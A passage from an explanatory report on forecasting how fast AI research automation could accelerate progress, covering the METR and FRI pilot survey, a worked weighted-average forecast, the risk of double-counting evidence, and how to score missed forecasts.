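Two other forecasts predate METR's assessment. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so it forecasts when automation will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

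### The METR and FRI pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments but no special knowledge of AI. METR and FRI asked them whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. If it grew 18-fold a year in those six years, it would have to grow about 5,800-fold a year for two years to match that.

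The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The organisers then asked how particular test results would change these answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap therefore came from doubt that AI would manage such projects. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly change either group's answer, partly because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

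The experts and superforecasters agreed on the pace but not on its consequences. When they estimated the chance of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split.

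The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that participants had understood the question differently. Even the outcome may be hard to settle, because METR's definition of equal performance relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge the economic value of models.

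| Forecaster | Forecast | Record that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superintelligence about a year after a superhuman coder | Surveys and judgement about AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Acceleration at Anthropic |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Mathematics |
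| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% for an explosion before 2029 | Returns to research on fixed compute |
| Naam, September 2026 | No sudden explosion soon | Returns to research |
| METR and FRI pilot, 2025 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold pace before 2029 | Mixed |

### A worked example

One question to forecast is how many years of progress, at the average pace of 2020 to 2024, a leading company will make in the first year after AI can do all of its research. If algorithms improved 3.6-fold a year in that period and training compute grew fivefold a year, one year of progress is 18-fold growth in effective compute, or about 1.25 orders of magnitude (OOM). We also assume that compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

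Extending the language-model record as a straight line gives exactly one year of progress, because that record defines the unit. In self-play games, researchers cut the compute needed for training by 0.8 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Adding 0.7 OOM for the growth in compute, then dividing by the 1.25 OOM in one year of language-model progress, gives 1.2 to 1.8 years of progress.

The record of returns to research gives more. Forethought's simulation put the chance of at least three years of progress within one year at 57%, and of at least ten at 18%. (It adds no chips, so these figures are slightly low for this question.)

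The forecast based on the acceleration at Anthropic starts from a pace of 2 in October 2026 and assumes full automation a year later. If the pace stays constant, the year after full automation brings 2 years of progress. If the pace doubles with every 4 years' worth of progress, that year brings 4.4. If it doubles with every 2 years' worth, the model fails about five months into that year because progress becomes infinite, but the year's total would presumably be well above 10. Treating the three cases as equally likely gives a 67% chance of at least 3 years of progress and a 33% chance of at least 10. METR measured this doubled pace against 2024 and 2025, when progress may already have been faster than the 2020 to 2024 average, so this row may also be too low.

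The weights below are illustrative, and so are the 5% and 10% chances in the first two rows, which allow for errors in the measured rates.

| Class | Years of progress | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 10 or more | Weight | Forecast without this class (3 or more, 10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model efficiency | 1 | 5% | 0% | 25% | 55%, 22% |
| Self-play games | 1.2 to 1.8 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 46%, 18% |
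| Returns to research | Median above 3 | 57% | 18% | 35% | 34%, 15% |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | 2 to more than 10 | 67% | 33% | 30% | 32%, 9% |
| All four | | 42% | 16% | 100% | |

The combined chance is the weighted average of the chances in each row. When a class is dropped, the remaining weights grow in proportion. Leaving out Anthropic nearly halves the chance of ten years of progress, while leaving out games makes little difference. Keeping only the first two classes gives a 6% chance of at least three years, and keeping only the last two gives 61%. Excluding a class matters more than any plausible adjustment to the weights among all four.

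Mathematics has no row because it gives no pace for this question. AI 2027's estimates have no row because they are judgements about automated AI research itself. Under its median estimates, a superhuman AI researcher does in less than six months what would take people 114 years. Giving that forecast even a 20% weight would raise the chance of ten years of progress to about 33%, so it is worth checking whether any combined forecast includes a row like this.

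### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone adds a fifth row for a forecast that restates the acceleration at Anthropic, with the same chances and weight as the original row. After rescaling, the combined forecast rises from 42% to 48% for three years and from 16% to 20% for ten, even though the new row adds no information.

It is easy to count the same evidence more than once by accident. Averaging the forecasts of Patel, Cotra and the AI Futures Project would count METR's assessment three times, because all three cite it. The forecasters also influence one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he chose his doubling time for uplift. The survey of five AI company researchers in Forethought's simulation also appears to be the one Kokotajlo and Lifland used to check their 25-fold speed-up,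 since the scenario and the average answer are the same.

These errors grow quickly when people update on several pieces of evidence in turn. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of an explosion, or odds of 1 to 4, and considers METR's finding three times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. The odds become 3 to 4, which is 43%. If she then treats Anthropic's automation figures and its staff polls as two further findings of the same strength, the odds become 27 to 4, or 87%. But all three partly reflect the same acceleration at one company, so the right answer is probably much closer to 43%.

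Agreement between methods can mislead for the same reason. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and became somewhat more confident. But each method only sets how much effective compute the milestone requires. The same model then calculates when companies will have that much, so an error in its compute forecast would move all three dates in the same direction. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs.

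The November extrapolations are even less independent. Most of them use Anthropic's employees, Anthropic's automation figures or METR's study of Anthropic. Their agreement on 2027 is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the choice of formula, but poor evidence that what comes next will resemble Anthropic's recent year. It is safer to assign a weight to the underlying record first and then divide it among the methods that use that record.

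### What a miss shows

Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a probability of under 4% to AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. If another forecaster had given 20%, the outcome should shift the odds between the two by a factor of five in that forecaster's favor.

That assumes the outcome is certain, and it isn't. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and its 80% share for AI is a guess. If there is only an even chance that AI's contribution reached 1.7, and the two forecasters were equally credible beforehand, the one who said 20% is favoured by about 1.8 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The group published separate distributions for its members, but these share a model, so their misses should count as closer to one than to three.

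It is also unclear which part of the model failed, and Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion when they looked into it. The model's starting values probably contributed. In August it assumed that the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, while METR's later line for Anthropic's version of the index rises by about 29. Kokotajlo also assumed that AI made programmers only twice as productive. Even a correct extrapolation from inputs that were too low would have missed in the same direction, so the result is stronger evidence against those inputs than against using uplift as a trend.

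Whether progress is behind or ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The first grading had also given 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. But the speed-up from AI that the group inferred in November is five months ahead of the scenario.

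Some of the errors were unrelated to the choice of class. The original model for forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive was meant to interpolate the speed-up minus one, but the code interpolated the speed-up itself. Halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, it used 3.06 instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this bug moved the median date by about nine months.

Older forecasts can be scored too. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters estimated how much more efficient training on ImageNet would become by the end of 2024 and of 2030, compared with AlexNet. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calculated that their medians implied the required compute would halve every 1.6 years between those dates. Epoch AI estimated from past data that it halved every 0.75 years. Over six years, the required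 compute would fall 13-fold at the first rate and 256-fold at the second.

Whether that is a bad miss depends on the measure. Hernandez and Brown, who compared networks at AlexNet's accuracy as the tournament question did, found a halving time of 16 months, which gives a 23-fold saving over six years. By that standard the forecast was only somewhat too slow. Epoch AI's faster rate also covers harder targets. Finding the least compute that anyone has used to match AlexNet would settle the 2024 forecast, but the 2030 one is still open. Neither result would be much evidence about language models, let alone about research without people.

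The superforecasters were further off on spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Hadshar reported in mid-2023 that a run had already cost more. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025. Some participants also forecast computing prices above what chips already cost, because they used outdated figures. Their mistake is not evidence against extrapolating the price trend, since extrapolating from current prices would have avoided it.
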